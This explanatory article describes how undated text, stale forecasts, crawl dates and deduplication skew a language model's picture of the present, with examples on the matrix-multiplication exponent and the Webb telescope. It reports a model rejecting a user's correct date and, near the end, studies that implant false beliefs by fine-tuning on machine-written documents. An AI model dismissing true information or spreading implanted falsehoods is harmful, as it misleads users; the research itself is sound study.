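# How stale forecasts and undated claims in training data distort a language model's picture of the present

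## How a model comes to have a picture of the present

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers build a model by fitting it to a huge body of writing, its training data, which spans many years and mostly lacks usable dates. People then use the model for months or years after the last of that writing appeared, and much of what they ask is about the present, such as who holds an office, which product is newest, or whether a scientific question is still open. The model's answers to such questions are its picture of the present, and they come from old text plus whatever the software around the model adds to the question. Sometimes this picture is merely out of date, but it can also include things people once expected that never happened.

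Matrix multiplication is an unusually clean example. The textbook method for multiplying two matrices (square tables of numbers, with n rows and n columns) takes on the order of n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs only about n^2.81 operations, and mathematicians have asked ever since how low the power can go. The lowest power that methods can reach, or come arbitrarily close to, is called the exponent of matrix multiplication and written ω (omega). It can't be below 2, because the product has n² entries and a method has to produce all of them. As Maier (2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, researchers had lowered the upper bound to about 2.371 by 2024, the lower bound had hardly moved, and many of them expected the true value to be 2.

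The true value of the exponent turned out to be 9/4. On 2 October 2026 OpenAI released a machine-generated proof that 9/4 is enough over the complex numbers. Other researchers soon proved the bound in their own ways and extended it to every field of numbers. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explained the result later that month. On 24 November OpenAI released the matching lower bound, which shows that no method can do better. The proof is by contradiction. A faster algorithm would let one compress a certain kind of network repeatedly, until it needed fewer resources than a separate theorem allows. OpenAI also formalized the value of the exponent in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

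Decades of papers, lecture notes and magazine articles therefore describe ω as unknown, and many suggest that it is probably 2. A model whose training data ends before the autumn of 2026 can learn about ω only from sources like these.

### From old text to answers

Before training starts, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model takes a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that the token that really did follow gets a higher probability. For a text of T tokens x₁, …, x_T, training lowers the quantity

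L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}),

which is the average surprise at each next token. The date of the text enters this formula only where the text itself mentions it. Suppose a corpus contains thousands of passages in which the words "the exponent of matrix multiplication is" lead on to "unknown" or "conjectured to be 2". L falls as those continuations become more probable, and it makes no difference to the sum whether a passage dates from 1990 or from 2024. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, make the more general point that training of this sort favours completing patterns over drawing inferences.

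Developers first run this procedure on a very large corpus, a stage called pretraining. Anthropic lists the training data for Claude Fable 5, a model from June 2026, as public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, which is text generated by software. The next stage, fine-tuning, is further training on a much smaller set of chosen examples and rated answers. It turns a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions in a particular manner. Fine-tuning can teach a model to mention that its information may be old, but most of its information about the world still comes from pretraining.

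The training cutoff, which developers publish, is the date after which a model's training data contains little or no text. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* gives 30 April 2026 for that model. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.2. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* gives March 2026, with a warning that the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025 in some domains. All these dates fall before OpenAI's first result on ω.

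A model can have more than one cutoff date. Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a training data cutoff separately from a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. For Fable 5.1, both are June 2026. For the older Claude Haiku 4.5, the reliable cutoff is February 2025, but Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* puts the end of its training data in July 2025. Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) reports that a model's effective cutoff, the date its knowledge of a given subject reaches, is often earlier than the stated one.

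The deployment gap is the time between a model's training cutoff and the moment a user asks it a question. Part of this time passes before the model is released. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November, more than four months after the models' June training cutoff. The gap keeps growing while a model is in use. Anthropic has committed to keeping Fable 5.1 available until at least September 2027, when its gap will exceed a year. During the gap, the correct answers to some questions change, which is called temporal drift. For example, the correct answer to "does anyone know the value of ω?" changed on 24 November 2026.

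Developers can give a model newer information without retraining it. The simplest way is through the system prompt, which is text the developer places before the conversation. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, Claude's website and mobile apps insert the current date there at the start of every conversation. Programmers who call the model directly do not get that prompt and have to supply the date themselves. A model can tell from the date that time has passed, but not what happened in the meantime, so developers sometimes write news into the prompt by hand. For example, Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), written for a model whose reliable knowledge ends in May 2026, recounts how US export controls led the company to suspend access to Fable 5 in June and instructs the model not to deny that this happened.

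Retrieval does the same job on a larger scale. Software fetches documents, for example through a web search, and places them in the model's input next to the question. OpenAI lists web search and file search among the tools that GPT-6 Astra supports. The parameters don't change, so the answer draws on both the fetched text and what the model learned in training. Mohsin and colleagues point out that the input has limited room for text, the ranking of documents is noisy, and the generated answer may follow the documents only loosely. A search for the exponent of matrix multiplication can also bring up Maier's article alongside Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021), which describes mathematicians "getting closer to their goal of reaching exponent two". To choose between them, the model needs to work out which is newer.

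### Words that move with the calendar

Linguists and philosophers call expressions like "currently", "next year" and "the latest" indexicals, because their meaning depends on the occasion of use. "Next year" means 2024 in an article from 2023 and 2026 in an article from 2025. A reader who knows the article's date works out the year without noticing, but no one can work it out without the date, even though the sentence looks complete.

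On 22 October 2026, Anthropic's *Models overview* recommended Claude Fable 5.1 for demanding reasoning. By 20 November, the same sentence recommended Fable 5.2. Fable 5.1's own page had also carried the label "Latest". Each statement was accurate when Anthropic published it, but anyone who kept only the October wording would have had a recommendation that went out of date eighteen days later, when Anthropic released the newer model. Such statements are undated claims if the surrounding text does not show when they were written, because their truth depends on a date that the reader does not have.

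Three dates matter for a page, and they can be far apart, as an article on the popular-science website IFLScience shows. In an undated passage, the article reports that most experts expect the exponent for matrix multiplication to come down to 2, so that multiplying two 100-by-100 matrices would take 10,000 steps, and it calls the route there "still a major open problem".

- The writing date is when somebody wrote the text. Here it has to come from clues. The article quotes a researcher who spoke to Quanta Magazine "earlier this year", and the web address of Quanta Magazine (2024)'s report on new work in the field contains the date 7 March 2024. That places the article in 2024, some time after the interview.
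- The crawl date is when software collected the page. For one stored copy that was 5 June 2026.
- The reference date is the time that a statement talks about, and it shifts from sentence to sentence. It is 1969 for Strassen's discovery, early 2024 for the interview, the writing date for the word "still", and some unnamed future year for the arrival at 2.

Someone who mistook the crawl date for the writing date would place the interview in 2026, two years late. The remark about the open problem would still be true under that date, because the problem was still open in June 2026. A crawler that visits in January 2027 will record the same remark with a newer date, but by then the remark will be false. It will be a stale claim, one that was true or reasonable when its author wrote it and no longer is. The figure of 10,000 steps is also stale. OpenAI's preprint, as Maier reports it, proves that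 multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for every n from 2 upward, which for n = 100 comes to 15,812.

### Four errors about the present

Suppose that on 5 December 2026 someone asks GPT-6 Astra, with web search off, for the exponent of matrix multiplication. The deployment gap is just over seven months. Given its training data, the model's answer will probably be that nobody knows the exact value, that the best known upper bound is about 2.371, and that many researchers believe the exponent is 2.

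This answer's main error is **treating a resolved forecast as open**. A resolved forecast is a prediction whose outcome people now know, whether or not the model has read about it. Here the prediction was that ω equals 2, and it failed. Calling the question open would have been correct on 23 November. A model with an April cutoff could hardly have done better, but it is still an error because a false answer misleads the user just as much when the training data made it unavoidable.

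A mathematical conjecture is an unusual forecast because its answer is fixed before anyone finds it. An election has no result until people vote, but ω was already 9/4 in 1969, and only human knowledge of it has changed since. The claim "nobody knows ω" was therefore true for more than fifty years, although "ω is 2" was never true. For the model, a conjecture and an election forecast are much alike, because in both cases the training text contains the expectation and lacks the outcome.

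A model may also **state an expected outcome as fact although it did not happen**. In the example, it would answer that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes essentially n² operations, without mentioning that this was a conjecture. In 2024, Quanta Magazine called n² "the lowest possible value", which in context meant the lower limit that researchers hoped to reach, but could easily be misread as a result they had already achieved. Experiments are needed to find out whether models really make this mistake, because the example cannot show it.

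The expected answer contains another fault, in its figure of 2.371. Here the model **gives a superseded fact as current**, as it might with a former officeholder or an old price. Something that was once the case has been replaced, and no prediction is involved. The inequality "ω is below 2.371" remains true, since 2.25 is below 2.371, but 2.371 is no longer the best known bound.

Finally, a model can **reject true recent news**. For example, when a user mentions that OpenAI has proved the exponent to be 9/4, the model might reply that no such proof exists, or that the user has probably misread a claim about an upper bound. It does so even though the correct information is in its input. The older text makes such a reply more likely, because a value of 9/4 contradicts what most experts in that text expected. In a well-known case from late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 rejected a user's correct statement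 that the year was 2025.

### Fabrication and ignorance

Plain fabrication is different from repeating an outdated claim. A model fabricates when, for example, it credits a 2019 theorem giving ω = 2.31 to a mathematician who never existed. One way to tell the cases apart is to look for a sentence that somebody once had good reason to write. There are many such sentences behind "major open problem" and "2.371", but none behind the invented theorem. An expected outcome stated as fact comes closest to fabrication, because the expectation was real but the model added the claim that it came true.

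Many writers call all of this hallucination. Mohsin and colleagues do too, but they sort hallucinations by cause. They list temporal decay as a fault of training data, along with noise and thin coverage, and separate these faults from the limits that follow from the theory of computation. One of their theorems about those limits is that, for any computably enumerable set of models, there is a computable function assigning the correct answer to each question such that every model in the set answers at least one question incorrectly.

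That f does not include the date, but the correct answer to a question about the present depends on both the question s and the time t, so it should be written f(s, t). If a model receives only the words of the question, and always returns the same answer h(s), it will be wrong at least once when the correct answer differs between two times t₁ and t₂, because h(s) cannot equal both f(s, t₁) and f(s, t₂). This is true however large the model is and however good its training data. Adding the date to the input removes this obstacle, but the model still needs information about what happened by t₂.

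Ignorance of recent events does not by itself make a model's answers false. Anthropic warns users that its models may not be aware of events after their cutoffs. If a user asks what OpenAI released on 24 November 2026, a model whose information ends in April can truthfully say so. If it replies that OpenAI released nothing about matrix multiplication, it makes a false claim about a period on which it has no data. The model can also truthfully say, whenever the user asks, that nobody knew the value of the matrix multiplication exponent as of April 2026, but the undated claim "nobody knows the value" became false on 24 November. The prompt for Claude Opus 5 is meant to produce dated answers, with an instruction to respond as a well-informed person from May 2026 would when talking to someone at the current date.

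## Why old text outweighs new text in training data

A training cutoff is the date of a model's newest training text, but most of the text is much older. A model can answer as if an event had not happened even when its training data covers the event, because pages from before the event outnumber pages from after it. A human reader would resolve this conflict by checking dates, but a model usually can't because most pages no longer have their dates when they enter the training data.

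### What happens to a page's date

Most training text comes from the web. Some companies run their own crawlers, programs that visit and save web pages. Public datasets mostly rely on Common Crawl, an archive of website snapshots that goes back to 2007. Each of its monthly releases covers roughly 2–3 billion web addresses, according to *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026). Common Crawl's crawler saves each page's code and the time of its visit.

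*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes the next steps in building a public collection of 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. Software extracts the main text from each page's code and discards menus and other repeated elements. A publication date that appears only in the code, a header or a footer can be lost here too. The resulting record has nine fields, and the only date is the crawl date. In this format, the 2024 IFLScience article on matrix multiplication would be dated June 2026.

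Text extraction usually removes the date a document was written. The crawl date is lost later, because ordinary pretraining turns only the text field into tokens. After that, the only evidence of a document's age is dates in the text itself and indirect clues such as names and prices.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) estimates the age of the pages in C4, a widely used dataset that Google researchers built from a single web crawl in April 2019. Because the true writing date was often impossible to obtain, the study looked up when the Internet Archive, a library of saved web pages, first indexed each of a million sampled addresses. By this estimate, 92% of the pages dated from 2011 to 2019, and some were 10 to 20 years older than the crawl. The estimate is rough because the Internet Archive had only about 65% of the addresses and sometimes indexes a page many months after its creation,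 which makes the page look newer than it is.

### Which copies survive

*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports that Common Crawl snapshots overlap heavily and that crawlers revisited many addresses whose pages had not changed. A page from 2014 can therefore enter the archive dozens of times, while a page from last month can enter it only once. Dataset builders try to remove the extra copies, a step called deduplication.

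Exact copies are easy to find. For near copies the usual tool is MinHash, which breaks each document into overlapping runs of words (five at a time in FineWeb) and computes a short signature from them. Comparing signatures gives a quick estimate of the similarity s of two documents, the share of all their distinct word runs that both contain. With the settings that Penedo and colleagues chose, the probability of catching a pair is

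1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴,

which is 92% for s = 0.8, 56% for s = 0.7 and only about 5% for s = 0.5. If editors have rewritten an encyclopedia article heavily over the years, its old and new versions can easily fall below the threshold, and then all of them stay in the dataset.

Deduplication can discard small updates. Suppose a 1,000-word page names a minister once, and the site's owner replaces the name after a change of government. The edit alters five of the page's 996 five-word runs, so the similarity is 0.99 and MinHash will almost certainly treat the two versions as duplicates. FineWeb keeps one randomly chosen document from each group of duplicates, so it may delete the version with the correct minister.

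Other builders prefer newer copies. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a model with public training data, describes keeping whichever near copy has the latest crawl date. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes the same rule, under which fewer than 20% of the pages collected around 2020 survived. The rule keeps the current text when a site has updated its own page, but it keeps outdated text when another site still hosts an old copy and the crawler visits that site last. It also makes a dataset look newer than it is, since old pages that are still online are kept under their latest crawl date.

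Penedo and colleagues found a reason to keep old copies when they tested how thoroughly to deduplicate FineWeb. They first removed near copies across all 96 snapshots, working back from the newest. This deleted up to 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots, but test models trained on the result hardly improved. Deduplicating each snapshot on its own left 20 trillion tokens instead of 4 trillion and produced better models. Keeping only one document per web address removed 71.5% of those 20 trillion tokens and made the models worse. FineWeb can therefore contain an unchanged page up to 96 times, once per snapshot. The benchmarks behind this choice measure common sense and general knowledge, not whether answers are current.

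The last step is mixing, in which builders decide how much of each source goes into training. Olmo 3's main pretraining mix is 76% web pages from Common Crawl and 0.04% Wikipedia and Wikibooks. Builders may also repeat chosen documents. Olmo 3's developers repeated web pages according to quality, and *FineWeb2* (2025) describes repeating them according to how many duplicates the earlier step had found. Neither rule depends on recency, but counting duplicates favours pages that have been online long enough for others to copy them.

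### How old versions show up in a model

In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) measured how this affects finished models. They define a model's effective cutoff for a source, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version the model matches best. To find it, they downloaded monthly versions of 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured how well each model predicted the first 512 tokens of every version.

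The researchers measured perplexity, which is e^L, where L is the average surprise per token, the quantity that training lowers. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. For each month, they discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of the values and averaged the rest, then rescaled the monthly averages to run from 0 to 1. The month with the lowest value is the effective cutoff. Because the low point is often broad, they advise reading the cutoff as a range of dates.

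For three older model families, Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J, the method worked as expected. All three had trained on the Pile, which includes a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, and their perplexity curves reached their minimum around that month. RedPajama's training data included a complete Wikipedia copy from March 2023, yet its curve was lowest in mid-2019. FalconRW, with web data up to February 2023, had its minimum around January 2020. Its builders had excluded Wikipedia's own website, so its training data contained the articles only as copies on other sites.

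To explain the gaps, Cheng and colleagues searched nearly 4 trillion tokens of training data for passages resembling the 5,000 articles. They counted a passage as a Wikipedia copy if its edit distance from some version of an article was less than 20%, and dated it to the month of the closest version. More than 80% of the Wikipedia copies in RedPajama's data predated 2023. Ai2 points out that this kind of check requires public training data. The team also ran the perplexity test on closed models but could not verify those results.

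The search revealed two causes. First, new crawls contain old pages. A Common Crawl snapshot from 2023 held versions of Wikipedia articles going back to 2016. Second, deduplication misses copies. C4 contained two copies of an article that differed only in spaces and line breaks, and RedPajama contained exact duplicates. Many builders also deduplicate each source separately, which, as *SlimPajama-DC* (2023) notes, leaves any overlap between sources in place. A dataset can therefore contain a recent copy of Wikipedia along with years of older copies from the web.

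Better deduplication can make a model less current. The Pile's builders deliberately included their 2020 Wikipedia copy three times, which offset the older copies from the web. Deduplication removed these repeats. When Cheng and colleagues tested a version of Pythia trained on deduplicated data, the sharp minimum at March 2020 was gone and the effective cutoff was earlier.

Newer models show larger gaps. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* For OLMo2-7B, whose training data runs to December 2023, the minimum fell in September 2018, more than five years earlier. For Llama 3.1-8B, with the same cutoff, it fell in May 2019. A few months of these gaps may come from the test itself, because Cheng and colleagues' article versions stop in April 2023. The gap averaged 2.71 years across 13 models, whereas an estimate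 based on verb tense came within about ten months of the training cutoff.

Van Adrichem and colleagues count the 2.71 years as error because they wanted a way to estimate the training cutoff, while Cheng and colleagues treat the gap as their finding. Both readings are reasonable, because a model can be trained on text from 2023 and still be most familiar with the 2018 wording of much-edited articles. But familiarity with old wording doesn't show that a model has outdated facts. It could find an old version of an article easier to predict and still name the right officeholder when asked.

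### Testing what a model knows about dated events

Asking a model questions avoids that difficulty and also works for closed models, whose developers don't usually release token probabilities. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLMLagBench*. They collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, used a language model to draft some 8,400 questions, and selected by hand 1,713 whose answers nobody could have known before the event, or about seven per week. One of the questions is who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024.

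Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct one. Its scores agreed well with those of two human annotators on 500 questions (Cohen's kappa of 0.81 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers then put the scores in date order and used an algorithm called PELT to find sudden changes in the average. PELT divides the series into periods so that the scores within each are as similar as possible, and adds a penalty for each extra break so that it doesn't split the series at random.

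| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Cutoff the model gives when asked | Detected breaks | Average score before first break | Refusals after last break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Nov 2024 | late 2023 | Nov 2024, Jan 2025 | 1.67 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | Apr 2024 | Feb 2023, Dec 2024 | 1.25 | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Dec 2023 | Dec 2023 | Feb 2023, Sep 2023 | 1.44 | 86% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Aug 2024 | Nov 2023 | Feb 2023, May 2024 | 1.11 | 46% |
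| GPT-OSS-120B | mid-2024 | Sep 2021 | Sep 2023 | 0.72 | 32% |

Grok 4's stated and measured cutoff dates agree closely. GPT-OSS-120B's score, however, falls from 0.72 to 0.19 nine or ten months before its stated cutoff, and the model still attempts about two thirds of the later questions. The cutoff dates models give for themselves are often less accurate than either the stated or measured dates.

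Claude Sonnet 4 averages 0.93 over a long middle period, from February 2023 to December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that models with this pattern were trained mainly on data up to early 2023 and later received a smaller amount of newer text. That may be true of some of them, but more than a dozen models from nine developers have a break in February 2023, and it would be odd if all nine had scheduled their training the same way. A change in the web data they share, or in the difficulty of the questions, could explain the shared date more simply. Part of the drop may also reflect caution from fine-tuning, because refusals lower the score and Claude Sonnet 4 declined 29% of questions in the first period and 47% in the second.

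A model's actual knowledge may also extend a few months past its stated cutoff, for example because the stated date covers only pretraining, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025). Some developers now give separate dates for pretraining and later training. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that Nemotron 3 Ultra's pretraining data ends in September 2025 and its later training data in May 2026, while DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot state no cutoff in the sources examined there.

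### Why the last months are thin

Even a perfectly deduplicated corpus would underrepresent its final months, because people keep writing about an event long after it happens. News reports come within hours, while analyses, court rulings, research papers and books take months or years. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of everything people will ever write about an event appears in the first month and 50% within the first year. Training data that ends one month after an event would then contain 40% as much text about that event as about an equally important one a year before the cutoff.

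For example, a corpus ending on 30 November 2026 would contain 57 years of writing in which the exponent of matrix multiplication was unknown, and six days of writing from after OpenAI proved the lower bound. Surveys and textbooks that give the value, 9/4, have not yet appeared.

Van Adrichem and colleagues found some direct evidence of the lag by counting phrases of the form "In 2015" in samples of OLMo2's pretraining data, which ends in 2023. The most frequent year was 2008 in the first stage of pretraining and 2010 in the second. The count doesn't show when the text was written, only which years it refers to, but it does show that the final years before the cutoff were still mentioned less often than these earlier years.

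Developers' own figures support this. Anthropic's *Choosing a model* says Claude Sonnet 4.5's reliable knowledge ends in January 2025, six months before its training data ends. Models also make more errors on economic statistics from closer to their cutoff. The gap between reliable knowledge and training data isn't inevitable, since Claude Fable 5.1 has none, and a developer can give recent text extra weight.

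### Nine hundred pages against one hundred

A small calculation shows how much these imbalances matter. Suppose that 1,000 undated pages contain the words "the transport minister is" followed by a name. On 900 pages it is the former minister's name and on 100 the successor's. If the model gives the former minister's name probability p, the average surprise at the name is

L(p) = −[0.9 log p + 0.1 log(1 − p)].

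Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.9/p = 0.1/(1 − p), so L is lowest at p = 0.9. Training therefore pushes the model to match the frequencies in its data. If the software picks each word at random according to its probability, the model names the former minister nine times out of ten. If the software always picks the most probable word, it names the former minister every time. A larger model does no better, because p = 0.9 is the best possible prediction of these pages.

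Suppose every page begins with its writing date, and all 900 older pages predate the handover while all 100 newer ones follow it. For a question dated after the handover, only the 100 newer pages are relevant, so the model gives the successor's name a probability of 1 regardless of the ratio of old pages to new.

Crawl dates are a poor substitute for publication dates. If the crawler revisited 300 of the older pages after the handover, 400 pages would have crawl dates after the handover, but only 100 of them would name the successor. The table shows this case and several others.

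| What changes | Pages naming the former minister | Pages naming the successor | Probability of the successor's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Each older page survives from three crawls | 2,700 | 100 | 3.6% |
| Builders include the newer pages three times | 900 | 300 | 25% |
| The 900 pages are copies of 90 texts, and deduplication keeps one of each | 90 | 100 | 53% |
| Pages carry crawl dates, and the question has a late date | 300 | 100 | 25% |
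| Pages carry writing dates, and the question has a late date | 0 | 100 | 100% |

Without dates or better deduplication, builders would have to include the newer pages more than nine times to make the successor the more probable answer. The Pile's builders included Wikipedia three times, which was enough to fix the effective cutoff of the Pile models because the Pile contained relatively little other web text.

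Some differences between real training data and the example can help the model answer correctly. Few pages use exactly the same words, and the model predicts a name from all the text before it. Some newer pages will describe the handover or call the old minister "former", and a question containing the word "current" or a year may resemble those pages more than the rest. Fine-tuning can also add examples of the right answer. But other differences make errors more likely. A minister who took office two months before the cutoff may appear on far fewer than 10% of the pages, and a page from after the handover may still name the predecessor because nobody has updated it, an error that even correct writing dates would not fix.

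The assumption that models match frequencies is only approximately true, though van Adrichem and colleagues found that OLMo2's probabilities for verb tenses after a given year were close to the counts in its training data. They also found that the order of training matters. OLMo2's second stage of pretraining used a smaller, curated set of documents whose tense counts implied a later current year, and the model's predictions shifted towards that year. A count over the whole corpus, like the one in the example, would therefore underestimate the influence of text that comes late in training.

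## What training on predictions teaches a model

Much of the old text in a training corpus is about what was then the future. Space agencies announce launch dates, companies announce products and economists publish forecasts. Training treats these sentences exactly like reports of past events, so it rewards a model equally for learning the wording of a forecast that failed and one that came true.

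Training on a forecast such as "the telescope will launch in 2018" teaches a model to associate the telescope with a launch and with the year 2018. The forecast also indicates when it was written, since anyone who writes "will launch in 2018" is almost certainly writing before the end of 2018. A perfect learner would give 2018 a high probability after "will launch in" and a low one after "launched in". Real models use the same parameters for both phrases, so training on one can change the predictions after the other. What a model can learn about the actual launch depends on the rest of the corpus.

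### When the outcome is known, missing or still to come

Suppose a city announces in 2014 that a new museum will open in 2017, but it opens a year late. Newspapers and travel guides report the opening, and these reports train the model to continue "the museum opened in" with 2018. Some reports give both years ("planned for 2017, the museum finally opened in 2018"), and to predict such a sentence well, a model has to store which year was planned and which was actual. Training doesn't compare the forecast with the outcome except through documents like these, so the model learns the report in addition to the forecast. Which year the model gives in an answer depends on the wording of the question and on how many pages support each year.

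Suppose a city announces that a museum will open in 2017, then quietly drops the plan. The training corpus may contain the announcement and nothing else. Since no page completes "the museum opened in" for this museum, the model has to extrapolate from other museums, where the next words are usually a year, and 2017 is the obvious candidate. Training gives no signal against that answer, because the loss is averaged over existing text and nobody reported that the plan was dropped. When a user asks about the museum, a model could still reason that one open since 2017 would have left reviews and exhibition notices, but next-token prediction does little to teach that inference.

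The outcome of a plan can also fall after the training cutoff. If a model's data ends in 2015, a good answer about a museum planned for 2017 says that, as of 2015, the city intended to open it that year. This case looks the same in the corpus as the abandoned museum, because both have an announcement and no later reports. To tell them apart, a model has to compare the announced year with its own cutoff. A lack of reports about a museum due in 2017 suggests that the plan was abandoned if the training data runs to 2024, but not if it stops in 2015.

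### A telescope with seven launch dates

NASA developed the James Webb Space Telescope with the European and Canadian space agencies for about $10 billion. In the late 1990s, NASA hoped to launch it in 2007. The agency then postponed the launch many times, and the table shows some of the dates it gave. The telescope launched on 25 December 2021.

| When NASA gave the date | Planned launch |
|---|---|
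| Late 1990s | 2007 |
| 2011 | October 2018 |
| September 2017 | March to June 2019 |
| March 2018 | about May 2020 |
| June 2018 | 30 March 2021 |
| July 2020 | 31 October 2021 |
| September 2021 | 18 December 2021 |

NASA's official launch date for the James Webb Space Telescope was October 2018 for about six years. By March 2019, the planned date had been March 2021 for only nine months. In the training data of a model with a March 2019 cutoff, the older date therefore probably appears on far more pages. Going by frequency alone, the model would give October 2018, even though that date had passed without any report of a launch. If a user asks in 2022 whether the telescope is in space, the model might answer that it launched in October 2018, presenting an expectation as a fact. It might also answer that the launch is planned for 2021, which was correct in March 2019 but is stale by 2022.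 Without retrieval, the best it can do is say that NASA, as of early 2019, planned to launch in March 2021.

Training data up to 2024 includes reports of the launch, the first images from July 2022 and many research papers. Few outcomes get so much coverage, so a model trained on it should normally give the right date, but the old pages can still affect its answers. Suppose the corpus contains 100 pages for each of the seven planned dates in the table, all written before the launch, and 300 pages written afterwards. Of these 1,000 pages, 600 give 2021 as the launch year, because three of the planned dates are also in that year, and no other year appears on more than 100. A model that matches these frequencies gives 2021 as the launch year 60% of the time. But 700 of the pages put the launch in the future, so the same model would continue "the telescope, which" with "will launch" more often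 than with "launched".

When an event is repeatedly delayed, the forecasts of its date are spread over several years, so no single wrong year dominates the training data. A forecast that nobody revises is worse in this respect, because every old page repeats the same value, even if it is wrong. The conjecture that ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, equals 2 is an unrevised forecast of this kind, though it has been neither proved nor disproved.

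Webb's launch was so accurate that the telescope had more fuel left than planned, enough to operate well beyond its ten-year goal and perhaps for 20 years. A model trained in 2026 can report that forecast, but its training data can't include the outcome.

### Announcements without a sequel

Most projects get much less attention than Webb. Whoever announces a project has a reason to publicize it, such as finding customers, and reporters can cover the announcement the same day. Often nobody has a similar reason to publicize a cancellation. The company stops mentioning the product and the promised date passes, so reporters have no particular day on which to cover the failure. Spectacular failures, such as rocket explosions, are an exception because they get more coverage than successes.

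Nobody seems to have measured how many forecasts in a training corpus have a follow-up there, so the size of this imbalance is unknown. Suppose organisations announce 100 projects, complete 60 and cancel 40, and writers report 90% of the completions but only 10% of the cancellations. The corpus then contains 54 reports of completion and four of cancellation, so 93% of the projects with a reported ending were completed. Another six completed projects and 36 cancelled ones have no follow-up, so the chance that a project without one was completed is 6/42, or 14%. A model that estimated this chance from reported endings would put it at 93%.

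More data of the same kind does not help, because multiplying all these numbers by a thousand leaves the percentages unchanged. The calculation assumes that enough time has passed for a follow-up to appear. If a project was due a month before the cutoff, the lack of a follow-up is much weaker evidence that it failed.

### Whether a qualifier survives training

Most forecasts are marked as forecasts by the future tense, words like "is expected to" or the name of the person predicting. A model that learned the mark together with the claim would be fairly safe from outdated beliefs, because "in 2016, NASA planned to launch Webb in 2018" remains true. No one seems to have published an experiment that trains models on the same claims with and without these marks. The nearest evidence comes from training on false statements.

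In the simplest such test, reported in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on sentences that connected an invented name to a famous person with either "is" or "is not". When they asked whom the invented name stood for, the model's answers showed that it had absorbed the "is" sentences better. On questions that required a further inference about the person's life, such as which country they lived in, the "is" sentences had no advantage. The result doesn't show whether the model ignored "not" on these questions or had learned little from either kind of sentence.

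During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, police reported legal action against 183 people, 24 of them for allegedly lighting fires on purpose. Facebook posts misreported this as more than 180 arrests for arson. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) fine-tuned a model on the misleading posts, on corrected versions of them or on neutral text. They then asked for summaries, opinions and public briefings on the fires, and collected 36 answers for each kind of training. The model asserted arson arrests in 15 answers after training on the misleading posts, in three after the corrected posts and in one after the neutral text. Many of the 15 answers repeated the story without the number 183. In a further test, the model still made the claim after training on posts that kept the misleading wording but gave the correct figure of 24.

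The corrected posts did little harm, which suggests that careful wording in the training text matters. But the model retained the gist of the misleading posts better than their details. A model might likewise lose a small detail such as "plans to" from a sentence about a launch, but the bushfire experiment did not test this.

Tian and Rizoiu found that a model's answers to direct questions can be a poor guide to what it has learned. They trained eight models on false capitals, such as Berlin for France, and then ran a game that used each model's yes-or-no answers to pick the capital from eight cards. In direct tests, the models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. In the game, the false capital was picked only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with models trained on the true capitals.

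With half as much false text, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Yet those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the pick changed from the true capital to the false one. Training on corrections restored the right answer to the direct question but did not fix the decisions that depended on it. Similarly, a model could give the Webb telescope's correct launch date while an old plan still affected a longer calculation.

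Claims about events after a model's training cutoff are especially easy to implant. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 machine-written documents for each false claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One claim was that in January 2025, after the model's cutoff, Indonesia had withdrawn its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Before this training, the model declined to answer about half of the open questions about such events because they fell after its cutoff, and afterwards it declined 20%.

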